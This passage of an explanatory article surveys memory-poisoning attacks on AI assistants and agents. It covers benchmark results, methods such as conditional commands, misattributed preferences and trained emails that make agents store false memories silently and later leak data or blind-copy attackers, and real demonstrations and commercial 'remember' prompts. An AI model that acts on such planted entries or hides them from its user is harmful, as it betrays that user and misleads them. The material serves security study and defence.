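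The division into strong and weak signals simplifies the attacks. Dash and colleagues class all compaction poisoning as strong, but their templates for it range from direct orders to claims written in the voice of the surrounding document, and a reader would hardly notice the mildest. The division still matters for defence, because the detectors they tried missed far more of the weak-signal attacks.

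### What MPBench measured

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark called MPBench to measure how well the attacks work. It contains 3,240 attack cases, 600 for each class except skill-procedure insertion, which has 240. Each case gives the agent an everyday task, such as reading a file or handling an email, and places the attack text in the material for the task. After the session, a separate language model judges whether the agent's memory contains the planted instruction or a paraphrase of it. A new session then begins with a related request, which tests whether the agent's response follows the planted entry.

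The researchers ran OpenClaw and HERMES with default settings and the same language model, GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw had no channel for writing skills, so they could not test it on the last class.

| Attack class | Signal | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: followed, if stored | HERMES: stored | HERMES: followed, if stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Strong | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
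| Conditional command | Strong | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Compaction poisoning | Strong | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Policy-conformant fact | Weak | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False precedent | Weak | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Skill procedure | Weak | n/a | n/a | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

The agents stored the planted content in 34.25% of cases on OpenClaw and 66.67% on HERMES. These are unweighted averages over the classes. Without the class that could not be tested on OpenClaw, the HERMES average would be 68.3%.

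Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate for a conditional command of about 70% on HERMES and 9% on OpenClaw. For a plain false fact, it is 27% on HERMES and 0.5% on OpenClaw.

Undisguised commands had the lowest storage rate of any class on HERMES and the second lowest on OpenClaw. This may be because developers train models to ignore orders inside documents, and a bare order is the easiest kind to recognise, but the experiment did not test this. Waiting for the user to say "yes" raised the rate to 76.00% on HERMES and 67.89% on OpenClaw.

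The two agents differed most on plain false facts, which OpenClaw stored in 8.33% of cases and HERMES in 64.50%. This class is the closest to a planted preference for Brand X, but it mixes claims about users with claims about the world, such as an invented company procedure, and Dash and colleagues do not report the two separately. An agent might be more likely to save one kind than the other, so 64.50% is only a rough guide to how often HERMES would store a false preference.

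MPBench also simplifies how hostile text reaches the assistant. In the email, Slack and web cases, the attack text came in a block next to the user's request, labeled as external and with an instruction to treat it as untrusted. A real agent would fetch the text with a tool, perhaps with no such warning. The results come from a single model, which OpenAI released in 2025, and newer models may respond differently.

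### Why HERMES was easier to poison

Both agents ran the same model, so the gap must come from the software around it. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how freely each agent writes memories and how automatically it reloads them.

HERMES has the more permissive write policy. By default, the agent can save entries without the user's approval, including during a background review after a conversation turn. This matters most for weak-signal attacks, which succeed only if the model saves a statement without being told to. HERMES now scans new entries for known attack patterns, according to Nous Research, but a bland remark about drinks would not match any.

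Dash and colleagues also blame a low compaction threshold of 2,200 characters. Nous Research's documentation instead describes this number as the maximum size of one memory file. When a new entry would exceed it, the agent gets an error and has to shorten or remove older entries before saving. Either way, HERMES has to condense its memory often, but the documentation gives less support to the idea that an attacker can trigger an automatic summary just by sending a long text.

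The agents differed even more in how they loaded memories. HERMES puts its memory files into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a planted entry is in the model's context whatever the user asks. The tested version of OpenClaw retrieved a memory only when the model called a search tool. Once a planted entry was stored, HERMES followed it in 64.70% of cases on average and OpenClaw in 17.40%, and the difference in loading probably explains most of that gap.

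OpenClaw has since changed its design. Its *Memory architecture* describes two memory files that the agent does load at the start of a session, if their contents come from trusted sources. The MPBench figures are therefore weak evidence of how today's OpenClaw would perform.

Two agents are also too few to separate the effect of writing from the effect of loading, since OpenClaw and HERMES differ in many ways at once. A newer comparison helps with this. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, gave one agent five different memory systems in turn, using the newer model GPT-5.6 Luna, and added an attack text to a single tool result in the first of several tasks. Four of the systems stored at least part of the text in about 98% of runs. Mem0 did so in 60.75%, perhaps because it uses a language model to extract facts and loses some detail on the way. (These rates count fragments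 of the attack text, so they are not comparable with MPBench's.)

Retrieval varied far more than storage. A-MEM, which searches notes on whole sessions, retrieved the planted text in 90% of later tasks. Graphiti retrieved it in only 33%, even though it had stored the text almost as often. Graphiti keeps a fairly complete record of each session but returns short facts about how things are related, and in one run the researchers inspected, those facts did not include the attack text. The agent did what the attacker wanted in 21% of later tasks with A-MEM and 8% with Graphiti.

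### A true statement about someone else

Every attack in MPBench needs an order, a falsehood or a hostile step. *Is it my preference?* (Bu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that can plant a preference with a truthful post. It uses social platforms for AI agents, such as Moltbook, where agents publish advice and learn from one another's posts.

The attacker's agent publishes a post recommending, say, a weather tool. The post includes a chat in which the agent's owner, labeled "user", says they prefer the tool. Everything in the post can be accurate, because it names its publisher, identifies the chat as one with the publisher's owner, and reports a preference the owner really has. Another person's agent reads the post and saves a note that the user prefers the weather tool. In that agent's memory, "the user" means its own user, who may never have heard of the tool.

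Bu and colleagues call this *role grounding misattribution*. Grounding a role means working out which person a word like "user" refers to. Let $\omega(a)$ be the person whom agent $a$ serves, and let $\rho$ be the function that maps a role to a person. By default, the victim's agent $a$ takes "user" to mean its own user:

$$\rho_0^a(\text{user}) = \omega(a)$$

In a chat that another agent $a^*$ has quoted, the same word refers to that agent's owner, $\omega(a^*)$. The memory should store a preference $v$ from that chat as $(v, \omega(a^*))$. The attack succeeds when the memory stores $(v, \omega(a))$ instead.

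The researchers tested this on a simulated platform modelled on Moltbook. They combined five memory systems (A-MEM, LangMem, Mem0, Hindsight and MemOS) with six language models, two each from the DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.8 and GPT-5.6 families. In each combination, the victim's agent first browsed posts that included the attack, then handled 500 requests about jobs, housing, shopping, research papers or weather. For each request it could choose among ten similar tools, one of which belonged to the attacker, so an agent with no preference would pick that tool about one time in ten.

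A second version of the attack aimed at private data. The post also said that the owner wanted more accurate results, and the attacker's tool had an optional field for something sensitive, such as a phone number or an access key. The tool's description presented filling in this field as the way to get more accurate results. The attack counted as successful only if the agent both chose the tool and handed over the data. This version is less truthful than the basic attack because the tool's description is misleading, even if the post is not.

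Bu and colleagues compared both versions with three other attacks, including the fabricated memories of Pulipaka and colleagues.

| Attack | Agent chose the attacker's tool | Agent also leaked private data |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names and descriptions written like advertising | 59.48% | 7.02% |
| Exaggerated praise for the tool and criticism of its rivals | 74.04% | 8.25% |
| Fabricated memory about the user | 68.95% | 47.63% |
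| Misattributed preference | 92.37% | 69.57% |

These averages hide large differences between models. In nine of the ten combinations that used a GPT-5.6 model, exaggerated praise steered the choice of tool better than the misattributed preference did, though sometimes only slightly. But praise never got those models to leak anything, while misattribution caused leaks in 18% to 66% of requests. For the DeepSeek and Qwen models, misattribution caused leaks in 68% to 97% of requests. A seller who only wants more customers may therefore do as well with exaggerated praise against some assistants, while a data thief has more reason to plant a false preference.

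The researchers followed 125 attack posts through three of the systems and classified every stored entry that included the attacker's preference. Mem0 attributed the preference to the victim's user in 78.1% of these entries, A-MEM in 75.7% and Hindsight in 99.0%. They attributed it to the right person in only 18.3%, 8.6% and 1.0%, respectively. Most of the rest were ambiguous, such as a note that another agent had said "the user" prefers the tool.

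Nearly all the harm came from memory entries that attributed the attacker's preference to the user. When such an entry was retrieved, the agent chose the attacker's tool for 93% to 96% of requests. When the retrieved entry correctly attributed the preference to the attacker's side, the rate fell to about 9% on both A-MEM and Hindsight, which is roughly chance. On Mem0, correct entries made no difference because all the relevant entries it retrieved in later tasks were wrong.

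The attack has two parts, and Bu and colleagues removed each in turn on Mem0. In the first, the post attributes the preference to the publisher's owner, as in "my owner prefers this" instead of "I prefer this". Removing this attribution raised the share of correctly attributed entries from 18.3% to 92.4%. The second part is the quoted chat, and removing it raised the share to 95.2%.

Handling quoted chats with care would not be enough to solve the problem, because other formats also worked. The researchers replaced the chat with a list of the owner's requirements, a report of the owner's feedback or an excerpt from the owner's notes. With one DeepSeek model, these posts steered the choice of tool in 51% to 100% of requests, depending on the format and the memory system. Like the quoted chat, each of them reports secondhand what some other agent's owner wants.

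### Why a correct source label did not help

A natural response to memory poisoning is to keep a better record of each stored claim's *provenance*, the source or channel it came from. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can lose that record by rewriting text from an outside page so that it looks like the user's history, an earlier preference or a confirmed procedure. Bu and colleagues ruled out this loss in their experiment, where every post and comment carried metadata identifying its publisher, and the metadata stayed attached through storage and retrieval.

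The label correctly identified who had published the post, but the agent needed to know whose preference the post described. To work that out, the agent has to identify the publisher as $a^*$, infer that "my owner" in the post means $\omega(a^*)$, and recognise that the "user" in the quoted chat is the same person. The memory systems tended to keep the word "user" and drop the surrounding text that explained it. The victim's agent then took "user" to mean its own user, as it does by default.

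A-MEM produced a fair number of ambiguous entries, which mention the attacker's agent but still attribute the preference to "the user". The publisher's name helped little in these entries. When A-MEM retrieved one, the agent chose the attacker's tool for 90% of requests, compared with 96% when the entry did not mention the attacker.

The systems seem to have misunderstood whose preference it was, rather than understanding this and recording it carelessly. When the researchers asked each system to label every entry as belonging to "my owner" or "other" while writing it, Mem0 chose its own user for 92.4% of entries, and A-MEM and Hindsight did so for all of them. The test is not quite conclusive because the question was about the wording of the new entry. A system that had already shortened the post to "the user prefers" might have answered differently about the original post. Reminding the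 systems before each memory update that the quoted "user" was someone else reduced the attack's success, which also suggests that they lacked this information when they wrote the entry.

Language models may be prone to this kind of error in general. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge who is speaking more by how a text sounds than by the tags that mark its source.

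The design of memory systems makes this problem worse. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) point out in *GroupMemBench* that developers built most of them for conversations between one person and one assistant. These systems use a user's ID to choose where to store a memory, but not to work out what a sentence means or whose view it expresses. When two statements conflict, the system overwrites the older one, even if they came from different people who disagree. On a test built from group conversations, the best memory system answered an average of 46.0% of questions correctly.

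A stored preference that the user never expressed is not proof of an attack, because the same mistake can happen without an attacker. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes an assistant that suggested a preference about who should narrate audiobooks. The user did not accept the suggestion and instead asked when their passport would expire. The memory system LangMem still stored the suggestion as the user's preference. When later asked to buy another audiobook, all four agents tested followed that preference without checking.

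## How often do these attacks work, in tests and in the field?

In a May 2026 study, Pulipaka and colleagues measured each of the three steps of an attack (storage, retrieval and use) separately. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, lists the study. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

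### Getting the false memory stored

The first test had 700 cases, each pairing an ordinary document with a false memory to plant. The documents included news articles, legal filings, patents and computer code. In 500 cases the researchers had what they call behaviour goals, trying to change what the assistant tells its user by planting a brand preference, a political belief or an invented personal detail. The other 200 cases had action goals, such as making an agent leak data or sabotage its own work. A case counted as a success only if another language model judged that the assistant had stored something with the same meaning as the false memory.

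When the assistant wrote its own memories, the researchers used one attack text for every document and changed only the false memory inside it. The text makes the document seem to end early, then adds a request to save something, written as if it came from the user. The researchers found it by having one language model write candidates and another criticise the failures, for about 200 rounds. They tuned the candidates on a cheap model and chose the final one using two older Claude models, so the search used none of the six models under test.

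The table gives the share of cases in which the false memory was stored, first when the assistant saved memories itself and then when a separate memory manager did.

| Model | Behaviour goals: assistant saves | Behaviour goals: manager saves | Action goals: assistant saves | Action goals: manager saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
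| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

A cruder attack succeeded much less often with some of these models. The researchers adapted it from earlier work by Raghav and Choong, who hid the false preference in a fake customer review. It planted behaviour goals in 79.0% of cases with DeepSeek and about 62% with Gemini and Kimi, but in fewer than 5% with the GPT models and never with Claude. With GPT-5.5, a better text raised the rate from 4.2% to 99.8%.

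Claude also responded differently from the other models when an attack failed. In 42% of the behaviour cases where it saved nothing, it openly refused, often warning the user about the instruction in the document. GPT-5.5 simply answered the user's question in 97% of the cases where it saved nothing. Both responses stop the attack, but only Claude's warnings tell the user that the document is hostile.

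The separate manager's lower rates depend on what it read. In this experiment it read only the user's question and the assistant's reply, so the attacker first had to get the assistant to repeat the false claim as a fact about the user. A manager that also reads the document might store the false memory more often. The rate also depended heavily on which model was the manager. In a smaller comparison of five managers across all six assistants, Claude Haiku 4.5 stored the false memory in 24.3% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 63.8%, the highest rate of the five. The main test used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

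### How much the wording and the setup matter

Pulipaka and colleagues tested 20 versions of the attack text on three models. Direct requests to save a memory worked in 97.5% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 95.8% with Kimi. When the text only mentioned the claim in passing, the rates fell to 8.3% and 3.3%. In MPBench, HERMES, which saves useful information without being asked, was far easier to attack with plain statements.

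Attacks also work better when the text sounds like the user. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) reports tests on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which first-person text planted its instruction in 83.0% of cases, compared with 54.4% for text that addressed the agent as "you" and 48.1% for impersonal text. In Pulipaka and colleagues' study, English attack text worked about as well inside documents in 20 other languages as in English ones.

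A larger uncertainty comes from how each assistant presents documents and memories to its model. Companies don't publish all of these details, so the researchers reconstructed each assistant's setup from leaked instructions and their own experiments. They then swapped the setups between models on a sample of 100 cases. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in 97% of cases with the ChatGPT-style setup, 3% with the Claude-style one and 1% with the Gemini-style one. Claude's rate rose from 36% with its own setup to 77% with ChatGPT's. The attack text used ChatGPT's name for its memory feature, which may have helped the attack in that setup. The 99.8% storage rate describes GPT-5.5 in one particular product design, and a company could lower it a great deal without retraining the model.

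The researchers repeated 25 attacks by hand on each of four live products to check that the reconstructions were realistic. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. In some of the failed attacks on Gemini, the assistant said it had saved a memory, but none appeared in the user's settings.

These checks show that the attack works outside the laboratory, but not how often. The researchers used only attacks that had already worked on the same model in their own tests, so a faithful reconstruction should have scored close to 100%. Claude's 24 out of 25 is therefore compatible with the far lower rates in the table. The researchers also checked only whether the live products stored the false memories, not whether they later acted on them.

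### Retrieval and use

Pulipaka and colleagues needed a similar number of stored memories for every model to compare the later steps fairly, but their attack had planted too few action goals in Claude. So they asked each model directly to save the false memories. When a model refused, they used a version of the memory that another model had written.

They then ran 400 new conversations or tasks with each model, without the hostile document. Half were related to the false memory, such as when the user who supposedly prefers Brand X asks for a party shopping list. The other half were unrelated. For behaviour goals, the simulated user talked with the model for three to six turns. For action goals, the model worked as an agent in a simulated OpenClaw workspace with files and tools.

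The next table shows the results for related topics. The retrieval rate is the share of stored memories that a small language model selected for the new conversation. The use rate is the share of conversations in which the false memory, once in the assistant's context, affected how the assistant behaved.

| Model | Behaviour goals: retrieved | Behaviour goals: used | Action goals: retrieved | Action goals: used |
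|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 42% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 54% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | 69% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 83% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91% | 78% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95% | 85% | 95% | 80% |

On unrelated topics, the system retrieved 3% to 8% of the behaviour memories and 13% to 18% of the action memories. Even when shown the memory, the models used it in at most 6% of unrelated conversations and 17% of unrelated tasks. Pulipaka and colleagues think a false memory works best when it looks like helpful background.

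The retrieval method can remove part of this protection. The researchers also tried searching by similarity of meaning, which returns a fixed number of memories even if none matches well. This search returned only five memories from a store of 40 to 60, but they included the planted action memory for 98% to 99% of unrelated tasks. A planted working rule apparently looks relevant to almost any request for work. Products that load every memory into every conversation skip retrieval.

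The models that stored planted memories most readily did not always use them most often. GPT-5.4 stored nearly every behaviour goal but used fewer than half of them, while Claude stored fewer but used 69% of them.

"Used" is also a generous measure for behaviour goals, because the judge rated each conversation from 1 to 4 and anything above 1 counted, even a faint trace of the false memory. For GPT-5.5, the false memory had some influence in 54 of the 100 related conversations but clearly shaped the answer in 37. A faint trace may be enough for an advertiser if it includes the brand's name. Promoting a product was on average the most successful kind of behaviour goal at this step, slightly ahead of invented personal details. Models often treated an invented health condition or money problem as a firm requirement and changed their advice to fit.

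Data theft was among the hardest action goals to get stored in memory, but once the memory was in a model's context, the model acted on this kind of goal more often than on any other. The researchers suggest that agents have trouble distinguishing a harmful data transfer from ordinary tool use.

### From three rates to one

As with the invented numbers earlier, multiplying the three rates gives the chance that an attack succeeds:

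$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{stored and retrieved})$$

For GPT-5.5, with a behaviour goal and a related later conversation, multiplying the rates from the separate tests gives $0.998 \times 0.92 \times 0.54$, or about 0.50. Pulipaka and colleagues also tracked individual false memories from the hostile document to the later conversation for every model except DeepSeek. The five end-to-end rates ranged from 41.0% to 73.9%, and each was higher than the product of the separate rates.

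| Model | Product of the three separate rates | Measured end to end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66% | 73.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67% | 69.0% |

The formula is exact only if the retrieval rate is measured on memories that the attack actually stored, and the use rate on memories that the system then actually retrieved. The separate tests measured storage on all 500 behaviour cases, but measured retrieval and use on 100 related conversations, with memories that the models had mostly saved on request. The end-to-end tests used the same 100 cases throughout, with memories that the attack itself had planted. In those tests, GPT-5.5's rates for storage, retrieval and use were 100%, 95% and 61.1%, so most of the gap comes from use.

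The researchers do not explain the gap. With only 100 conversations per model, the use rate of 54% has a margin of error of about ten points, so chance could explain the difference for GPT-5.5. But the difference is in the same direction for all five models, which suggests that memories that get through one step are more likely to get through the next. Claude used 82.5% of the planted memories that it had stored and the system had retrieved, compared with 69% in the separate test. Perhaps the false claims Claude saved looked more innocent than the ones it rejected, so it had less reason to question them later.

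For action goals on related tasks, the end-to-end rate was 60% to 66% on four models and 3% on Claude. The study's abstract gives a higher range, saying that planted memories caused the attacker's action in 60% to 89% of evaluations. That range excludes cases where the memory wasn't stored or retrieved, and the 60% is Claude's rate. The abstract on ICML's site describes the range as a share of successful injections, while the full paper describes it as a share of successful retrievals. On unrelated topics, the end-to-end rate was at most 1% for behaviour goals and 5% for action goals.

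If the Brand X marketers use a text as good as this one, they can expect to influence the answer about half the time when a visitor to their page later asks the same assistant about drinks, though the rate varies a good deal by model. They have almost no influence on the visitor's other conversations.

### Newer models and better attacks

These models were current in spring 2026, and most later tests also use models from that period. But Yang and colleagues' comparison of five memory systems, published in November 2026, used the newer GPT-5.6 Luna. An ordinary attack text led the agent to follow the attacker's instruction at least once during later tasks in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system.

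Yang and colleagues then had a language model adapt the text to each memory system by trial and error, which raised the range to 30–71%. With Letta, which keeps some memories permanently in the model's context, the share of later tasks affected rose from 15% to 46%. Adapting the text mainly made the agent more likely to follow it after retrieval, and hardly changed how often Letta stored it.

When an agent follows a planted instruction, the memory system may record what the agent did, creating a second memory that favours the attacker. Yang and colleagues found these extra memories in all five systems. They suggest that several matching memories can make the instruction look like an established habit.

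Attacks succeed less often when the assistant's memory already holds a user's ordinary conversations. When Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations before starting the tasks, the attack succeeded in none of the later tasks with Letta and in 5.3% with Memora, the system with the highest rate. Most published tests start with an empty or nearly empty memory, so they may overstate the risk to someone who has used an assistant for a year. But an attacker may need only one success, and with Memora the agent followed the planted instruction at least once in 45% of runs.

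Evidence on how quickly the effect fades is mixed. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, handled up to five harmless question-answering tasks between the attack and the test. The attack's success rate fell from 86.7% to 50.0% for filling in forms, but only from 93.3% to 86.7% for email.

Better attacks also change how safe a given model looks. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker a single email, with no chance to see the agent's reaction and try again. They trained a language model to write such emails by testing them on a local imitation of the victim's agent and rewarding those that made the agent store a false memory without telling the user. The final test used a real email server and mixed the hostile email with ordinary ones. An attack counted as a success only if the agent stored the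 memory, gave no sign of it in its reply and acted on it in a later session.

By this stricter standard, the attack worked in 87.5% of 56 cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and in 71.4% on Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same Claude model did best in Pulipaka and colleagues' study, where attacks on it had end-to-end success rates of 52% for behaviour goals and 3% for action goals. The two studies used different software and different false memories, so the better emails may explain only part of the difference. Still, Claude's low rates in the earlier study measure its resistance to one text, and a determined attacker would try others.

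Users may not notice the later harm either. In one trial in *ZoneClaw* (2026), an attacker planted a rule in an agent's memory about whom to copy on emails. The agent followed it, sending the email the user had requested to the right person and a blind copy to the attacker's address.

### Demonstrations on real products

Security researchers had attacked the memories of commercial assistants well before these studies. In May 2024, Johann Rehberger showed that a shared document, an image or a web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT. That September he published a more serious attack on ChatGPT's Mac app, which planted an instruction to send the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to a server he controlled. The instruction carried over into every new conversation. OpenAI stopped the data from leaving the app by that route, but outside content could still plant memories.

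In February 2025, Rehberger attacked Gemini in a similar way. He hid an instruction in a document that would take effect only if the user later typed an ordinary word such as "yes". This was an early example of the conditional commands that Dash and colleagues tested in MPBench. Google rated the attack low in both likelihood and impact. Gemini also showed a notice whenever it saved a memory, so an attentive user could have spotted and deleted the false one.

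In October 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked a test travel assistant built on Amazon Bedrock, a service that companies use to build their own assistants. The assistant read a hostile web page, and the page's instructions ended up in its end-of-session summary. In later sessions, the assistant quietly sent the user's conversation to the researchers' server. Unit 42 did not consider this a flaw in Bedrock itself and recommended Amazon's existing filters for hostile prompts.

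Researchers carried out all of these attacks on their own accounts as demonstrations. The demonstrations show that an attack was possible on a particular product at a particular time, and vendors have since changed those products.

### Companies that already try it

The best evidence of memory poisoning outside research comes from Microsoft, which published its study of "Summarize with AI" buttons in February 2026. Over 60 days, its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found more than 50 different prompts aimed at the assistants' memory. The prompts came from 31 real businesses, including a security company, across 14 industries such as finance, health, legal services and food.

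The most aggressive prompts contained the usual claim that the company is a trusted source, plus whole passages of advertising for the assistant to store, including lists of product features. Some prompts concerned health or financial advice, where a biased answer could do real damage.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants stored the text or whether anyone received a different recommendation as a result. Its example of a finance chief who signs a large contract on a poisoned assistant's advice is hypothetical. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour in Copilot. It attributes this to several measures, including filters for known attack patterns and a clearer separation of the user's instructions from outside content.

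The figure of 50 prompts probably understates how many companies do this. A button on a website leaves no trace in email traffic unless someone sends the link. Microsoft's published search queries also match words such as "remember" and "trusted", so a similar search would miss a more subtly worded prompt. This may be partly why every prompt Microsoft found contained an explicit command to remember.

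Ready-made tools have made the practice easy. Microsoft traced the prompts to publicly available software such as CiteMET, a free package of code for adding these buttons to a website. Sellers advertise such tools as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs" (SEO, or search engine optimisation, means getting a site to rank higher in search results). Website plugins do the same job, so a marketer needs no technical skill.

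Criminals have shown some interest too. In May 2026, the security company Socket reported on TrapDoor, a program for stealing cryptocurrency that had spread through 34 software packages. Yang and colleagues cite the report as further evidence that harmful instructions can persist in an agent's memory.

Since the summer, warnings have been easier to find than documented victims. In November, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reported new warnings from security experts. In August, TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* described a threat model from the security company Forcepoint, in which hidden text on a web page becomes a "fact" that an agent trusts weeks later in unrelated tasks. Pulipaka and colleagues' results suggest that the effect on unrelated tasks is the least likely part of this scenario, at least when the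 memory system selects entries by relevance. It is harder to judge whether the effect could last for weeks, because the tests above count conversations or tasks since an attack rather than days.

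## Is shilling the right comparison?

Shilling and memory poisoning have much the same aim, so the vocabulary of shilling also suits memory poisoning. But defences against shilling depend on how fake profiles work, so they may not stop memory poisoning if it works differently. The table pairs the main ideas from shilling with their nearest counterparts in an assistant's memory.

| Shilling | Counterpart in memory | What they have in common | How well the pairing holds |
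|---|---|---|---|
| Push | A planted liking | The aim | Well for the aim, poorly for the means |
| Nuke | A planted aversion | The aim | As above, and an aversion can act as a veto |
| Segment attack | An entry that surfaces only on related questions | Selection by similarity | Well, though it selects questions instead of people |
| Bandwagon filler | Plausible context around a false claim | An ordinary appearance | Mostly verbal |
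| Attack size | Repetition of the claim | More copies can help | Partly, since one copy can be enough |
| Probing attack | Practising on one's own copy of the assistant | Trial and error | Well |

### Testing the pairs

Push and nuke describe what an attacker wants, so the terms carry over easily to memory poisoning. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), a paper on attacks through social media posts, notes that a planted bias affects every request for which the assistant recalls it. The methods are less alike. On a five-star scale, the most a fake customer can do to a rival drink is give it one star, and real customers' ratings still count. A stored note that the user is allergic to something in the rival's drinks could take those drinks off the shopping list altogether. This is an inference from Pulipaka and colleagues' finding that models often treated invented health conditions as firm requirements.

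A sentence can also push one product and nuke its competitors at once, as in a note that the user buys Brand X and no other cola. Burke and colleagues wanted a segment attack to do the same for a book, but found this hard with ratings. A fake profile that gives other romance novels low ratings no longer resembles the profiles of romance readers, so it loses its influence on their recommendations.

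For attacks with mixed aims like this, Burke and colleagues proposed measuring the attacker's payoff. If $w_k$ is the value of outcome $k$ to the attacker, and $P(k)$ and $P'(k)$ are its probabilities before and after the attack, the payoff is

$$\delta = \sum_k w_k \left(P'(k) - P(k)\right)$$

This formula doesn't depend on ratings, so it applies to memory attacks unchanged. It would let a tester weigh a mention of Brand X against a leaked password, which a plain success rate counts equally.

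The segment attack has a closer match in memory. A fake profile influences what Ann is shown only if the recommender rates it as similar to her profile, just as a stored entry influences an answer only if the retriever rates it as similar to the question. In *InjecMEM* (2026), the attacker exploits this by planting an entry in a single interaction. The entry combines an anchor, which gets it retrieved, with a command trained to keep working in varied contexts. *MemPoison* (2026) places a related attack at the hardest of its three levels, in which an entry does nothing in routine use and causes harm only in a particular context.

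The segment attacker has to design profiles to target horror fans, whereas the memory attacker can often rely on the retriever to do the targeting. The comparison doesn't hold for memories that load every entry into every conversation.

Bandwagon filler and plausible context have less in common. Ratings of bestsellers give a fake profile its influence by making it overlap with nearly everyone's. Plausible text around a false claim mainly helps get the claim stored, and the memory writer may then discard that text. An attacker may not need the surrounding text at all. In an example from *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a user has 20 Spotify playlists and a poisoned memory gives the number as 15. The false entry is worded just as a true one would be. By contrast, a fake profile that contained only a five-star rating for Brand X would share no ratings with Ann's and would have no effect on her.

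Attack size can badly mislead a defender. Suppose Ann has 20 equally similar neighbours whose ratings of Brand X average 3, and a fake user who rates it 5 replaces one who rated it 3. The average rises to only $(19 \times 3 + 5)/20 = 3.1$, so the marketer needs more fakes. Now suppose one of an assistant's 500 stored entries is planted. The attack size is 0.2%, but if no other entry mentions drinks, the planted one is the assistant's only evidence about them when the user asks for a party shopping list. The relevant count is the number of entries that reach the model for that question.

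Repeating a claim helps a memory attacker because it makes the claim look important to a summariser, and perhaps like an established habit to the agent. Ordinary entries can also keep a planted one from being retrieved, which may be why Yang and colleagues' attacks mostly failed in memories already full of harmless conversations. Memory attacks therefore have something like the attack size of shilling, but it works more through competition for retrieval than through averaging.

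An assistant is easier to probe than a live shop, where each probe takes resources and carries some risk of discovery. An attacker can practise on their own account with the assistant or build a local imitation, as Zhang and colleagues did.

### A false record about a real person

Shilling creates fake users, whereas memory poisoning adds false entries to a real user's record. An operator who finds a fake account can delete it without harming anyone. Deleting an entire poisoned memory would also erase the user's genuine entries, so someone has to separate the false entries from the true ones.

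Recommenders and assistants also differ in how they should use other people's tastes. A recommender is supposed to treat a stranger's liking for Brand X as evidence about Ann, and shilling exploits that inference. An assistant's memory is supposed to hold only its own user's preferences. In the misattribution attack that Bu and colleagues describe, the assistant mistakes a stranger's preference for its user's, an error that roughly reproduces collaborative filtering.

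A rating can only raise or lower one item on a fixed scale. An attacker who writes sentences can attribute a claim to the user, extend it to all future purchases and declare that it overrides earlier notes. A poisoned film recommender can at worst recommend bad films, whereas a sentence planted in an agent's memory can also cause the agent to act. *Your Agent, Their Asset* tested 12 attack scenarios on four models, using a live copy of OpenClaw with access to services such as Gmail and the payment company Stripe. Altering any one of three parts of the agent's lasting state (its capabilities, identity or knowledge) raised the average attack success rate from 24.6% to between 64% and 74%.

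Dash and colleagues emphasise that one write to memory can also be enough. Shilling researchers usually ask what share of the profiles an attacker must supply, but that question has no direct equivalent when a single entry can determine the assistant's answer.

Burke and colleagues described an attack that enters the system in a way more like this one. Some recommenders judge products by their descriptions instead of by other customers' ratings, and an attacker can falsify those descriptions. They compared this to search engine spam, in which a web page's author adds misleading keywords. The Brand X page also works through content the attacker controls, but it falsifies the description of the customer instead of the product.

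### Polluting one person's history

Attacks on a real user's record have their own literature. In *profile pollution*, an attacker corrupts one real user's history so that the system draws the wrong conclusions about that user. *Take This Personally* (Xing, Meng and colleagues, 2013) demonstrated the attack on YouTube, Google search and Amazon.

The attack used cross-site request forgery, in which a web page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site, which treats the request as the visitor's own action. The attacker first works out roughly how the service uses a person's history, then picks "seed" videos, searches or products that should bring up the target, and puts hidden requests for them on a page. When someone opens that page, the service adds things they never watched or searched for to their history.

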